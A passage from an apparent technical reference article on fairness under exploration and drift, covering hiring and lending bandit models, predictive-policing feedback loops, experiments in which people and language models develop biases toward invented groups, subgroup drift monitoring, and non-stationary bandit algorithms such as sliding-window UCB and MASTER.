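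Exploration did not always narrow that gap. In the test with two bands of good risks, a better cut-off could widen the difference between the groups' acceptance rates. A large enough λ removed the difference but reduced the payoff. Kilbertus and colleagues also point out that the Florida records themselves are probably affected by selective labels, so the test treats an already filtered population as if it were complete.

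### Equal groups, unequal hiring

Competition for a limited number of places can shut out a group even without a threshold. In Komiyama and Noda's model, N firms take turns to hire one worker each. Every firm sees K₁ majority and K₂ minority candidates and hires the one with the highest predicted skill. In the simplest version, candidate i from group g has a single observable characteristic xᵢ, such as a test score, and a skill of

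yᵢ = θ_g · xᵢ + εᵢ,

where θ_g is what a point on the test is worth in that group and εᵢ is the part that nobody can predict. Firms discover a worker's skill only after hiring, and they share what they learn.

The two groups have the same distribution of scores and the same θ. Firms don't know this, so they estimate θ separately for each group, which is sensible because a reference letter or an exam result can mean different things for people from different backgrounds. The firms are not prejudiced, but they don't explore, because each has one vacancy to fill and only later firms would benefit from the lessons of a risky hire.

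Suppose the first few minority hires do worse than their scores suggested, and the estimate of θ for the minority falls close to zero. Firms then predict a skill near zero for every minority candidate, however high the score. If each vacancy attracts only one candidate from each group, the majority candidate eventually has such a poor score that the firm hires the minority candidate, and the result helps correct the estimate. Komiyama and Noda prove that in this balanced case regret grows no faster than about √N.

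The speed of the correction depends on how much candidates' scores vary. In the simulations, scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so 6.7% of majority candidates score below zero. With a standard deviation of 1, only 0.13% would, and the corresponding factor in the bound on regret would be about 50 times as large.

A larger majority pool makes these opportunities rarer, because they depend on every majority candidate scoring below average. Each of the K₁ majority candidates for a vacancy has an even chance of scoring above average, so all of them score below average with probability 1/2^K₁. Over N vacancies, this happens N/2^K₁ times on average, which is less than once if K₁ exceeds log₂ N. Ten majority candidates per vacancy are enough to bring the average below one for 1,000 hires, and 20 for a million.

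Komiyama and Noda prove that under this condition, with one minority candidate per vacancy, firms may never hire from the minority again after the initial trial hires. The probability of this falls no faster than a power of log N as the number of hires, N, grows. If it happens and the majority pool is ten, firms miss the best candidate in at least one of every 11 vacancies on average, or about 90 times in 1,000 hires. Regret then grows in proportion to the number of hires. The theorem does not show that exclusion is likely. Also, a pool of ten that meets the condition for 1,000 hires no longer meets it for 2,000.

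To see how often exclusion occurs, Komiyama and Noda ran 4,000 simulations of 1,000 hires each, with two minority candidates per vacancy and 2, 10, 30 or 100 majority candidates. Perpetual underestimation was rare when the groups were the same size and became more frequent as the majority pool grew. In the standard set-up, each group's number of trial hires equals its number of candidates per vacancy, so the system starts with more data on a larger majority. The simulations therefore combine two disadvantages of being a minority, more competition and a smaller initial sample. The study, later published in *Management Science* (Komiyama and Noda, 2024), draws its evidence from theory and simulation, not from hiring records.

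### Subsidies and interview quotas

Because no single firm gains from exploring, Komiyama and Noda consider paying firms to do it. Their first scheme uses upper confidence bounds. If a candidate's predicted skill is 2 but could plausibly be as high as 5, a firm that hires the candidate receives a subsidy of 3. Firms then rank candidates by the higher figure, and the subsidy shrinks as data on the group accumulate. Both regret and total spending grow no faster than about √N, but the payments never stop entirely.

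A hybrid scheme ends them. It pays the subsidy only while the amount is larger than

a · σ · |θ̂_g|,

where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, θ̂_g is the current estimate for the group, and a is a number the government chooses. With a at 1, this is the typical spread in predicted skill among the group's own candidates. Once the uncertainty is smaller than that, ordinary differences between candidates are enough to get some of them hired without help. The formula also protects a group whose estimate has fallen close to zero, because the cut-off for ending the subsidy falls with it.

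Regret still grows no faster than about √N, while total spending grows only with powers of log N. A higher a ends payments sooner but allows more regret. The regret bound contains a factor of exp(a²/4) and the spending bound a factor of exp(3a²/4)/a², which are 1.3 and 2.1 when a is 1. Reducing a to 0.5 lowers the regret factor to 1.1 but raises the spending factor to 4.8. In the simulations, the hybrid scheme with a at 1 cost much less than the permanent subsidy and had lower regret, probably because it led to fewer unnecessary minority hires. The guarantee assumes that θ never changes. If θ does change, it is harder to determine whether exploration may ever stop.

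The second remedy is the Rooney Rule, which America's National Football League introduced for senior coaching jobs. It requires employers to interview minority candidates but does not require them to hire any. In Komiyama and Noda's version, each firm interviews two finalists, one from each group, and the interview reveals something about skill that the test score does not. An underrated minority finalist can therefore win the job by doing well in the interview.

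Interviews alone don't solve the problem, because without the rule both finalists can come from the majority. The theorem for this case requires at least two above-average majority candidates for every vacancy, which raises the pool needed for 1,000 hires from 10 to 14. With the rule, perpetual underestimation ends, though this can take a very long time if interviews reveal little.

But when the majority pool is large, the two most promising candidates often both belong to it, and the Rooney Rule keeps one of them out of the interview, even after firms have learned the true value of θ. In the simulations, a permanent rule led to more regret than no rule. Dropping it after 100 hires gave lower regret and fairer hiring, which is why Komiyama and Noda favour temporary measures.

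### Small leads that grow

Feedback can also inflate a group's record, as when police find more crime in a district because they patrol it more. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign and colleagues model this with an urn that holds balls of two colours, one for each district. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the matching district. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that colour. Suppose patrols find crime on 11% of days in one district and 10% in the other. Despite this small difference, the first district's share of patrols slowly approaches 100%. To correct this, the police add a ball after finding a crime only with a probability equal to the other district's share of the urn, so fewer of the crimes found where patrols are frequent are counted. If the first district's share is s, it gains balls at a rate of s(1 − s) × 0.11 and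 the other at (1 − s)s × 0.10. Patrols then settle at about 52% and 48%, in proportion to crime. Like the 1/π₀ weights, this cancels the effect of looking more often in one place.

People can develop similarly lopsided views from their own choices. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021) tested this in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, using two online experiments with 2,404 participants. Players visited a fictional city with four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, they chose someone from one group to help with a small business and earned a cent if it went well. In the main condition, people from every group succeeded 90% of the time. For comparison, the program chose the people for other players, ten from each group.

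In the larger experiment, players who chose for themselves picked their favourite group about 20 times and their least favourite about six times. Afterwards, everyone estimated each group's success rate. The table ranks the groups from best to worst as the players rated them.

| Condition | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players chose | 84% | 72% | 62% | 52% |
| Program chose at random | 90% | 84% | 77% | 68% |
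| Players watched someone else's choices and results | 89% | 75% | 65% | 54% |

Players who met equal numbers from each group still judged the best and worst groups to be 22 points apart, so part of the spread comes from ranking noisy impressions. Among players who chose freely, the gap was 32 points. The effect of free choice on the spread of estimates was moderate (0.43 standard deviations), much smaller than the 1.14 in the first experiment, which had about 50 people per condition. Players who only watched were at least as biased as those who chose, which suggests that the lopsided sample causes the bias rather than a feeling of control.

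Bai and colleagues reproduced the pattern with Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that does explore. It keeps a probability distribution over each group's possible success rates, draws one value from each distribution every round, and picks the group with the highest value. All groups start with an expected rate of 50%. One success raises a group's expected rate to 67% and a second raises it to 75%, while untried groups stay at 50%, far below their true rate of 90%. So the group that happens to do well first gets most of the later choices.

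Every group was equally good, so players lost nothing by sticking with a favourite and their regret was zero. In the hiring market, the exclusion showed up as regret because firms missed talented individuals, but here only the groups that players passed over were harmed. Low regret therefore doesn't prove that groups were treated fairly. When the true success rates differed widely, from 10% to 90%, players did find the best group and judged the groups more accurately, though their impressions of the groups they rarely chose remained poor.

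### Language models and invented groups

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 16 language models play a hiring version of this game. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The model acts as a consultant to the mayor of a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, it fills a job, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide or janitor, by choosing among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups. It immediately learns whether the hire succeeded. The chance of success was 90% for every group in every job. Each model played 30 games with each style of prompt.

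To measure the outcome, Wu and colleagues sorted the jobs into four classes by how much warmth and competence people associate with them. They then calculated

stratification index = 2 − average of H(p_g),

where p_g is the distribution of group g's hires over the four classes and H is its entropy in bits, a measure of how evenly the hires are spread. The index is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the classes and 2 if each group works in only one class.

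| Who made the assignments | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Fair random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human players in an earlier experiment | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the most advanced models | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The index would be 1.39, for example, if each group had 85% of its hires in one class and 15% in a second. Newer and larger models separated the groups more than their predecessors did. Claude Sonnet 4's index was over eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test for social bias, tended to do worse here. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

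For most models, these preferences seem to have come from early luck within each game, because the assignments of groups to jobs varied between games about as much as they did between human players. If the preferences had come from training, perhaps as associations with the invented names, the same groups should have ended up in the same jobs in every game. Claude Sonnet 4 was more consistent when it answered directly, so a fixed preference for certain names or positions may explain part of its high score.

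Wu and colleagues then tried to reduce the separation:

- **More randomness or reasoning.** Asking the models to reason step by step helped a little, often not significantly. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, had no significant effect on three of the four models they tested.
- **Harder jobs.** Cutting the success rate to 10% led to more exploration, since no group did well enough to become a favourite. The effect varied. Llama 4 Maverick's index was 0.31 when it reasoned step by step but 1.23 when it answered directly.
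- **More information about applicants.** In a version about resettling refugees, adding age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42.
- **A different goal.** General appeals to fairness worked only sometimes. Adding diversity to the stated objective worked best and brought almost every model except Gemini below the level of random assignment.

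On the last measure, an index below that of random assignment means that the models spread the groups more evenly than chance would, which they can do without learning anything from the outcomes. This is harmless when all groups are equally able. Wu and colleagues note that when ability differs between groups, enforcing diversity can reduce the number of successful hires.

In a further test, the groups had different abilities. Each group had a 90% chance of success in one class of jobs and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, and running 80 rounds did not help. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the influence of early results. But the task would be hard for anyone, because trying all four groups equally in all four job classes yields only five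 trials per combination in 80 rounds, too few to distinguish 90% from 85% reliably.

The success rates in that test differed between groups but stayed fixed throughout each game. Bai and colleagues, Komiyama and Noda, and Kilbertus and colleagues also held each group's ability constant, so none of these experiments shows what happens when a group improves after the system stops choosing it.

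## What does drift do to estimates for a small group?

While a group's repayment rate stays the same, a lender can use every past outcome, and its estimate improves each month. Under drift, old outcomes reflect earlier repayment rates. If the rate rises by one point a month for two years, the average over all the lender's records ends up about 12 points below the current rate, no matter how many loans it includes. The lender therefore has to drop old data and estimate from a window of the most recent applications. This harms the estimate for a small group more, because the group has few outcomes to begin with.

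### The best window

The calculation here is this reference's own. Suppose a share p of applicants belongs to a certain group and the lender accepts a fraction a of them. A window of w applicants, counting all groups together, then contains paw outcomes for this group. If a single outcome has variance s², their average has variance s²/(paw). Meanwhile, the group's repayment rate moves by d with each application, always in the same direction. The outcomes in the window are on average w/2 applications old, so the estimate lags by dw/2. Adding the variance to the square of the lag gives the mean squared error:

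MSE(w) = s²/(paw) + d²w²/4.

A longer window reduces the noise but increases the lag. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window,

w* = (2s²/(pad²))^(1/3),

and the square root of the mean squared error at that window is

error* = (√3/2) · (2s²d/(pa))^(1/3).

Suppose the lender with 900 majority and 100 minority applicants a month accepts half of each group. Let s² be 0.16, the variance when 80% of borrowers repay, and let d be 0.00001, or one point a month.

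| Estimate | Window, in applicants | Outcomes in it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, best window | about 1,900 | 865 | 1.7 points |
| Minority, best window | 4,000 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| Minority, majority's window | about 1,900 | 96 | 4.2 points |
| Minority at 5% acceptance, best window | about 8,600 | 43 | 7.5 points |

Without drift, the only error would be noise, which would shrink towards zero as data accumulated. After ten years and 120,000 applicants, the error would be 0.2 points for the majority and 0.5 for the minority. With drift, each group's error has a floor that remains however long the lender waits. The floor depends on pa, the number of outcomes per application, so refusing more of a group's applicants raises it. Halving the error takes eight times as many outcomes per application. Accepting every minority applicant would lower that group's floor only from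 3.5 points to 2.7. If drift were a tenth as fast, the minority's error would still be 1.6 points.

Errors of this size matter near the threshold. Suppose both groups' repayment rates have risen by a point a month to 75%, so lending to either is profitable when c is 0.7. If the lender uses the best window for each group, its estimate falls below 70% less than 1% of the time for the majority and about 14% of the time for the minority. With minority acceptance at 5%, the latter figure rises to about 45%. If the lender then refuses even more of the minority, it raises the floor again, unless it keeps making some exploratory loans.

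The formula assumes that outcomes are known at once, that drift is steady, and that the lender doesn't correct for it. Repayments take time, and at this rate of drift a three-month wait would add three points of lag for both groups. If the rate wandered at random, the minority's floor would be about 1.7 times the majority's instead of 2.1 times. A lender that knew the drift was steady could fit a trend line and remove the lag, and one that knew both groups were moving together could use the majority's trend to correct the minority's old data. That correction would make the minority's estimate worse if only one of the groups had changed.

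### The same law in learning theory

Learning theorists have studied this trade-off since the early 1990s. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, consider an algorithm that sees one outcome at a time while the distribution moves by at most Δ between outcomes. If the algorithm learns from the latest r outcomes, its statistical error is of order √(ν/r) and its drift error is of order rΔ, where ν measures the complexity of the rules it chooses among. The best r is of order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), which gives a total error of order (νΔ)^(1/3).

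This is the same cube-root law as above, with time measured in outcomes instead of applications. Both groups' repayment rates drift at the same speed, but the minority's rate moves further between observed outcomes because they are less frequent. A group's rate moves by d/(pa) from one observed outcome to the next, which is about 0.002 points for the majority and 0.02 points for the minority. The minority's figure rises to 0.2 points if the lender accepts only 5% of the group.

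No algorithm can avoid this error floor in the worst case. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that for any learning method there are drifting distributions on which, with probability at least 1/8, its error is at least a constant multiple of the best trade-off. Drift is easier to handle when changes keep reversing, so that the distribution never moves far from its present state. Old data then stay useful, and a long window does no harm.

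A real lender does not know d, so it cannot compute the best window. Mazzetto and Upfal propose an algorithm that does not need d. It starts from the latest outcome and keeps doubling the window as long as the latest r outcomes and the latest 2r outcomes give similar estimates. They prove that its error is within a constant factor of the best trade-off, and that it tends to zero when there is no drift.

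The constants in the proof are a problem for small groups. When its stopping rule is applied to a single repayment rate and allowed a 5% chance of failure, it cannot stop before the window holds 1,024 outcomes, because until then it tolerates a difference larger than any that could occur. The lender's minority group takes about 20 months to produce that many outcomes, and by then its repayment rate has moved 20 points. A later method, in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024), estimates the statistical error from the data, which can give tighter bounds.

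### Drift that overall monitors miss

Many lenders and hospitals watch a model's overall performance and intervene when it worsens. Suppose the repayment rate of minority borrowers drops from 80% to 60% while nothing changes for the majority. The lender makes 500 loans a month, 50 of them to the minority, so the overall repayment rate falls by only two points. For a change of size D to reach three standard errors, the lender needs about

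n = 9s²/D²

outcomes. With s² at 0.16, a two-point fall takes 3,600 loans to detect, or just over seven months. A monitor that tracked the minority separately would need 36 loans, which takes about three weeks.

In general, if a group receives a share q of the loans, an overall monitor takes 1/q times as long to detect a change in that group as a separate monitor does. At 5% acceptance, with the spare loans going to the majority, the minority gets five of the 500 loans each month. Detection takes seven months with the separate monitor and 60 years with the overall one. Changes in the two groups can also cancel out. If the majority's repayment rate rose by 2.2 percentage points while the minority's fell by 20, the overall rate would not change.

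Experiments show the same weakness. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, generated artificial loan applications and gradually changed the approval rule for one randomly chosen subgroup. They tested four common detectors that track a model's errors, with 100 runs for each subgroup size, half of them without drift. All four were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up roughly 10% of the data or more. None did well on smaller subgroups, where they missed drift but did not raise more false alarms. In one run with a 2% subgroup, the model's accuracy for that subgroup fell to zero while overall accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

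Credit-risk research can also miss errors in small groups. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018 to test ways of maintaining a model. Their system checks every year for data drift and measures how well the model ranks borrowers and how well it is calibrated overall. It recalibrates or retrains the model only when these measures cross set thresholds. This cut retraining-related costs by about 73% compared with retraining every year, with only a modest loss in ranking quality. But the system doesn't check groups separately, so a large error for a tenth of borrowers could look like a small error overall. It also retrains on the same three-year window for everyone.

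Overall accuracy can also stay level while errors move from one group to another. *FMMO* (2026) injected covariate shift into a model's age and race inputs. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the false-positive rate rose by 32.55% for the protected group and 26% for the other.

### Watching every group

*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) proposes DriftInspector, a method that monitors subgroups directly. It compares a model's performance in a recent window with its performance in a reference window, separately for every subgroup that makes up at least 1% of the training data. In a census data set of 48,842 people, this meant 192,099 overlapping subgroups, such as women under 36 who work in the private sector.

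An experiment compared DriftInspector with seven detectors that monitor only overall performance, creating drift by flipping the outcomes of people in one subgroup at a time. On average across subgroup sizes, DriftInspector missed 15% of the drifts, while two well-known detectors, DDM and ADWIN, missed 25% and 45%. DriftInspector raised a false alarm in only 1.6% of the runs without drift.

Checking so many groups requires a strict standard of evidence. At a threshold of three standard errors, about 500 of the 192,099 subgroups would trigger an alarm by chance. DriftInspector uses a threshold of five, at which chance would produce about 0.1 alarms. But for the lender above, this threshold raises the number of loans needed from 36 to 100 and the wait from three weeks to two months. The method also needs outcomes. Giobergia and colleagues list loan approval among the settings where outcomes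 gradually arrive, but they arrive only for approved loans.

Another approach is to monitor the disparity itself. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) monitor adds up how far a figure exceeds an allowance at each step and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. It can detect small, persistent changes, but only after a delay. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), researchers adjusted models' decisions to try to keep disparities below 0.1, then simulated a shift that partly undid the correction. Of 21 combinations of model and data set, nine triggered an alarm almost immediately because the adjustment had never brought their disparity below 0.1. Five triggered one seven or eight steps into the shift, and seven, including the models for the lender Lending Club, never did. One model's disparity rose from 0.01 to about 0.13, but not for long enough to trigger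 an alarm. The researchers chose the size of each shift, so these results don't measure how often real models become unfair.

Setting the alarm threshold is also difficult. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a CUSUM monitor on simulated patients across 16 diseases. False alarms and missed shifts depended much more on which random set of patients the simulation drew than on the disease. A threshold that suited one set of patients did not carry over to another, so a hospital could not simply copy one that worked elsewhere.

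### Gaps that come from noise

Small samples delay the detection of real gaps and also create apparent ones. Suppose the lender's two groups repay at the same rate, and each month it compares 450 majority loans with 50 minority loans. Random variation will put one group or the other ahead. If the lender records only the size of the gap and not its direction, these differences don't cancel out. With s² at 0.16, the average recorded gap is 4.8 points.

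This can distort comparisons between an old model and its replacement. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, give an example in which the old model treats two groups identically and the updated one has a five-point gap. With 500 relevant cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, the old model appears on average to have a two-point gap, while the estimate for the updated model is almost right. On average, the audit therefore finds an increase of about three points instead of five. Averaging over ten periods makes the result more stable but doesn't remove this error. In simulated audits of this example, the standard 95% interval contained the true increase only 12% of the time.

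Ceross and Zhu also simulated 2,000 audits of models that are updated at fixed intervals while conditions change for one group. Each audit covered ten periods of 1,250 records and tested whether updating had changed the gap in true-positive rates by more than half a point. The standard method was inconclusive in 1,919 audits, right in 78 and wrong in three. Another method used an interval of the same width but positioned it differently around the estimate. It was right in 376 audits but wrong in 43, including 13 where it reported a reduction that had not happened. An organisation that prefers clear answers could easily choose the second method, even though it is wrong more often.

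The total number of records can also be misleading. Roy and colleagues point out that a gap in true-positive rates depends on the number of positive cases in the smaller group. For a lender, these cases are minority applicants who would repay. For a hospital model that predicts deaths, they are patients in the smaller group who die, and there may be very few of them.

### Fairness drift in real records

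Clinical AI researchers use the term "fairness drift", which *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines as performance drift that differs across subpopulations. The largest measured case described here comes from Davis and colleagues' study of operations on US veterans, in which the accuracy gap between women and men widened over ten years for all three models.

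The pneumonia model showed fairness drift: its accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients. Recalibrating the model four times improved its performance for both groups but did not close the gap. However, none of the three models showed a significant trend in the calibration gap between Black and white patients.

Even this study had too little data for some comparisons. The 2013 test set had about 2,600 operations on women and, at the overall death rate, fewer than 30 deaths among them. The share of deaths that the mortality model identified seemed to be 8.6 points higher among women than among men, but the 95% interval ran from 22.5 points in men's favour to 21.5 in women's. Davis and colleagues compared only Black and white patients because the other racial groups were too small. Native American patients had 11,396 operations between 2014 and 2023, or about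 290 a quarter, with perhaps three deaths. A quarterly check could therefore barely measure the mortality model's performance for them.

In credit, *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* tested an update that recalibrates each group separately. The update reduced the difference in acceptance rates between groups by an average of 2.6 points without changing how well the model ranked applicants. This result is more encouraging than that of the veterans study, where updates aimed at the whole population sometimes helped men more than women. But the credit test included simulated recession conditions. Separate recalibration also needs enough recent outcomes from each group, and a lender that rejects most of a group's applicants will not have them.

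Census data provide the clearest example of fairness staying stable. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained models on 2014 survey responses from across the United States to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then tested them on every year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the gap between the shares of white and Black people the models classed as high earners stayed essentially constant. Models that satisfied demographic parity in 2014 still did in 2018. The 2018 data set covers nearly 1.7 million people, so noise is unlikely to have hidden a large change. However, there was no recession in those four years, and there were no selective labels because the survey records everyone's income.

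The results were much less stable across places. When Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state and tested it in another, both accuracy and fairness could change in either direction. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) used the same survey to check theoretical limits on how much demographic parity can change. For the move from 2014 to 2018, one limit was higher than the real change but of the right order of magnitude. A lender could use such a limit to estimate how bad a gap might get, but not to find out whether one has opened.

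More data do not necessarily reduce disparities either. Ding and colleagues also compared a model trained on about 50,000 people from 1994 with one trained on about 1.6 million from 2018. The share of high earners correctly identified differed between white and Black people by 11.5 percentage points in the older data and 14.8 in the newer. They attribute the disparity to persistent social inequality, which leaves groups with different rates of high income. The comparison is imperfect because the $50,000 threshold for high income was worth much less in 2018, but it shows that precise estimates do not guarantee equal treatment.

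How records are weighted can determine whether a gap between groups narrows or widens. In another census example, Ceross and Zhu compared an employment model updated at fixed intervals with its original version, over ten survey waves in 29 states. When every record counted equally, updating narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points. When they weighted the same predictions by the number of people each record represents, updating widened the gap by 0.53 points. Under equal weighting, the false-positive rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points even though the gap narrowed.

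An average can also look stable when problems are confined to very small groups. In *DriftFair*, Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether households own their homes, then applied it to other states. Equality of opportunity between men and women averaged 0.989 out of 1, and retraining with extra synthetic data raised it only to 0.990. Their method found pockets where errors had become more common, but most contained only about ten people, and the one in Florida contained three. Three records are too few to tell whether the model has become unfair to people like these or has just made a few ordinary mistakes.

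## How much should a system explore when the world changes?

The optimistic lender in the earlier example stopped lending to applicants who repay 65% of the time once it was confident they fell below the 70% threshold. This was correct while the rate stayed at 65%. If outside drift later raises the rate to 75%, the lender will not find out and will keep refusing people it should accept.

Many bandit rules never stop exploring completely because their bonus grows slowly with time, as in √(2 log t / n), where t counts rounds and n counts trials of the option. But they test a losing option less and less often. Suppose a group repays 60% of the time, ten points below the threshold. After t applications from the group, the rule has made about 200 · log t loans to it. Around the 10,000th application, it approves about one application in 50, and around the 100,000th, about one in 500. With so few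 loans, the group's repayment rate may recover and fall again before the rule detects the change.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that this is unavoidable for any rule that tests so rarely. Let R be a rule's regret over T rounds in which nothing changes. Within broad limits on how often the rule tests, there is another world, in which a poor option becomes the best one for a while, where the rule's regret is at least

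C · T / R,

with C a constant that depends on the rewards. The better a rule does in a fixed world, the worse it can do in a changing one. With T at 10,000 and ignoring constants, a rule with a regret of log T, about 9, in the fixed world risks more than 1,000 in the other. A rule that accepts a regret of 100 in the fixed world can hope for 100 in both, and no rule can guarantee less than order √T in both.

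Another simulation ran for 10,000 rounds with three options. The first succeeded 50% of the time and the second 30%. The third succeeded 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it succeeded 90% of the time. A standard upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule detected the improvement quickly, because it had not yet tried the third option often enough to rule it out. It detected the fall very slowly, because by then the option's average was based on about 2,000 rounds at the 90% rate. Bringing that average down to 50%, the first option's success rate, would have taken nearly 8,000 rounds at the 40% rate, and only 5,000 rounds were left. A rule for a changing world therefore has to forget old outcomes as well as collect new ones.

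### Forgetting on a schedule

Garivier and Moulines analyse two ways to forget. Sliding-window UCB looks only at the last w rounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, it scores each option by

average reward in the window + √(ξ log w / N),

where N counts the option's trials in the window and ξ is a constant of about ½. As old trials drop out of the window, N falls and the bonus grows, until the rule tries the option again. With a window of 1,200 rounds, a group that repays 20 points below the threshold gets about 90 loans in every 1,200 applications, and that rate never declines.

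Discounted UCB gradually forgets past outcomes by multiplying their weights by a factor γ just below 1 each round. With γ at 0.9975, as in the simulation, an outcome from 400 rounds ago counts 37% as much as a new one. Both rules recovered from the two breaks much faster than the standard rule did. In a second test, they also tracked an option's success rate as it rose and fell in smooth cycles, which the standard rule failed to do.

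To choose the best window or discount, the user has to know the number of rounds and roughly how many breaks there will be. Steady drift has no countable breaks, so Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure change by its total amount instead. Their variation budget V limits the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any option's mean reward:

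Σₜ maxₖ |μₜ(k) − μₜ₊₁(k)| ≤ V.

One jump of 50 points and a slow slide of 50 points use up the same amount of the variation budget V. With K options over T rounds, the best achievable regret provably grows as (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), apart from a factor logarithmic in K. The proof of the lower bound divides time into batches, with a new best option drawn at random at the start of each. Its lead over the others is too small to find reliably within a batch, and nothing learned in one batch helps in the next.

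Their algorithm, Rexp3, comes close to this limit by dividing the rounds into batches and restarting after each one. Within a batch, it gives each option a weight that grows with the rewards the option earns. It usually picks options in proportion to their weights, but in a fixed share of rounds it picks at random. At the end of the batch, it resets all the weights. With two options, 10,000 rounds and V = 1, a batch lasts 518 rounds and the random share is 3.9%. With V = 8, a batch lasts 130 rounds and the share is 7.9%. Eight times as much change means restarting about four times as often and exploring about twice as much.

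*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that periodic restarts, sliding windows and discounting all achieve the best possible order of regret under a variation budget V. The choice among them affects constant factors and ease of use more than the growth rate of regret. A poor guess at V matters more, because it sets the wrong memory length for any of these methods. If V grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, regret does too, even when the guess is correct.

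### Restarting after an alarm

Scheduled restarts throw away good data when nothing has changed. The alternative is to run a statistical test alongside the bandit and restart only when it detects a change. The test needs fresh outcomes from every option, including those the bandit avoids, so these methods usually add forced exploration, a minimum number of trials that the bandit would not have made.

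*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a general framework with three interchangeable parts: a bandit algorithm, a change detector and a forced-exploration schedule. The framework outperformed the leading alternatives in nine kinds of bandit problem. Letting the bandit algorithm guide the forced exploration shortened the delay in detecting changes.

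A constant rate of forced exploration is hard to choose without knowing how many changes will come. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) lets the rate decline over time and resets it after each detected change. The gap between exploration phases grows roughly with the square root of the time since the last reset. Ignoring constants, the algorithm explores every 10 rounds after 100 rounds without a reset, and every 100 rounds after 10,000. It loses less reward to exploration while the world is stable, but takes longer to notice the next change.

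Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, designed a method called MASTER that needs no advance information about drift. It runs many copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm over periods of different lengths:

1. MASTER divides a block of rounds into intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and starts a fresh copy in some of them at random. In a block of 1,024 rounds, an interval of 256 gets a copy with probability 1/2 and an interval of four with probability 1/16.
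2. In each round, the copy with the shortest interval decides. A copy that has run for a long time rarely tries options that once looked poor, but a fresh one tries them all.
3. Each copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the best available reward. If a copy earns clearly more than the lowest estimate so far, some option must have improved. If rewards fall well short of the estimates, something must have got worse. In either case, MASTER restarts.

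The regret is of the same order as if the user had known the amount of drift. The table compares the methods, leaving out constants and the number of options. L is the number of stable periods, which is one more than the number of changes.

| Method | Order of regret | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window UCB | √(LT log T) | T and the number of breaks |
| Discounted UCB | √(LT) · log T | T and the number of breaks |
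| Rexp3 | V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | T and V |
| Detector with forced exploration | √(LT), up to logarithms | T, and that changes are not too close together |
| MASTER | the smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T, up to logarithms | nothing about the drift |

Over 10,000 rounds, √(LT) is 173 for two breaks (L = 3), and V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) is 464 for V = 1. The comparable figure in a fixed world is 100. If the world changes a little in every round, L equals T and the first formula gives the trivial bound T, so only the second is useful.

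MASTER's guarantee has little practical value, because the logarithms and constants in it are enormous. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) proved that neither of MASTER's tests can trigger in fewer than 1.24 billion rounds. A lender with 1,000 applications a month would need over 100,000 years to reach that many. The bound on regret is higher than the largest possible regret until about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds.

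They also ran simulations with five options, 100,000 rounds and about ten changes at random times. MASTER never detected a change and performed much like an algorithm that restarts at random. When each change moved some options by 10 to 40 points, three methods with change detectors raised eight or nine alarms on average. In a harder version, the worst option became the best by at most five points, and those methods raised only one to four alarms. A rejected group becoming slightly better than the accepted ones would be this harder kind of change.

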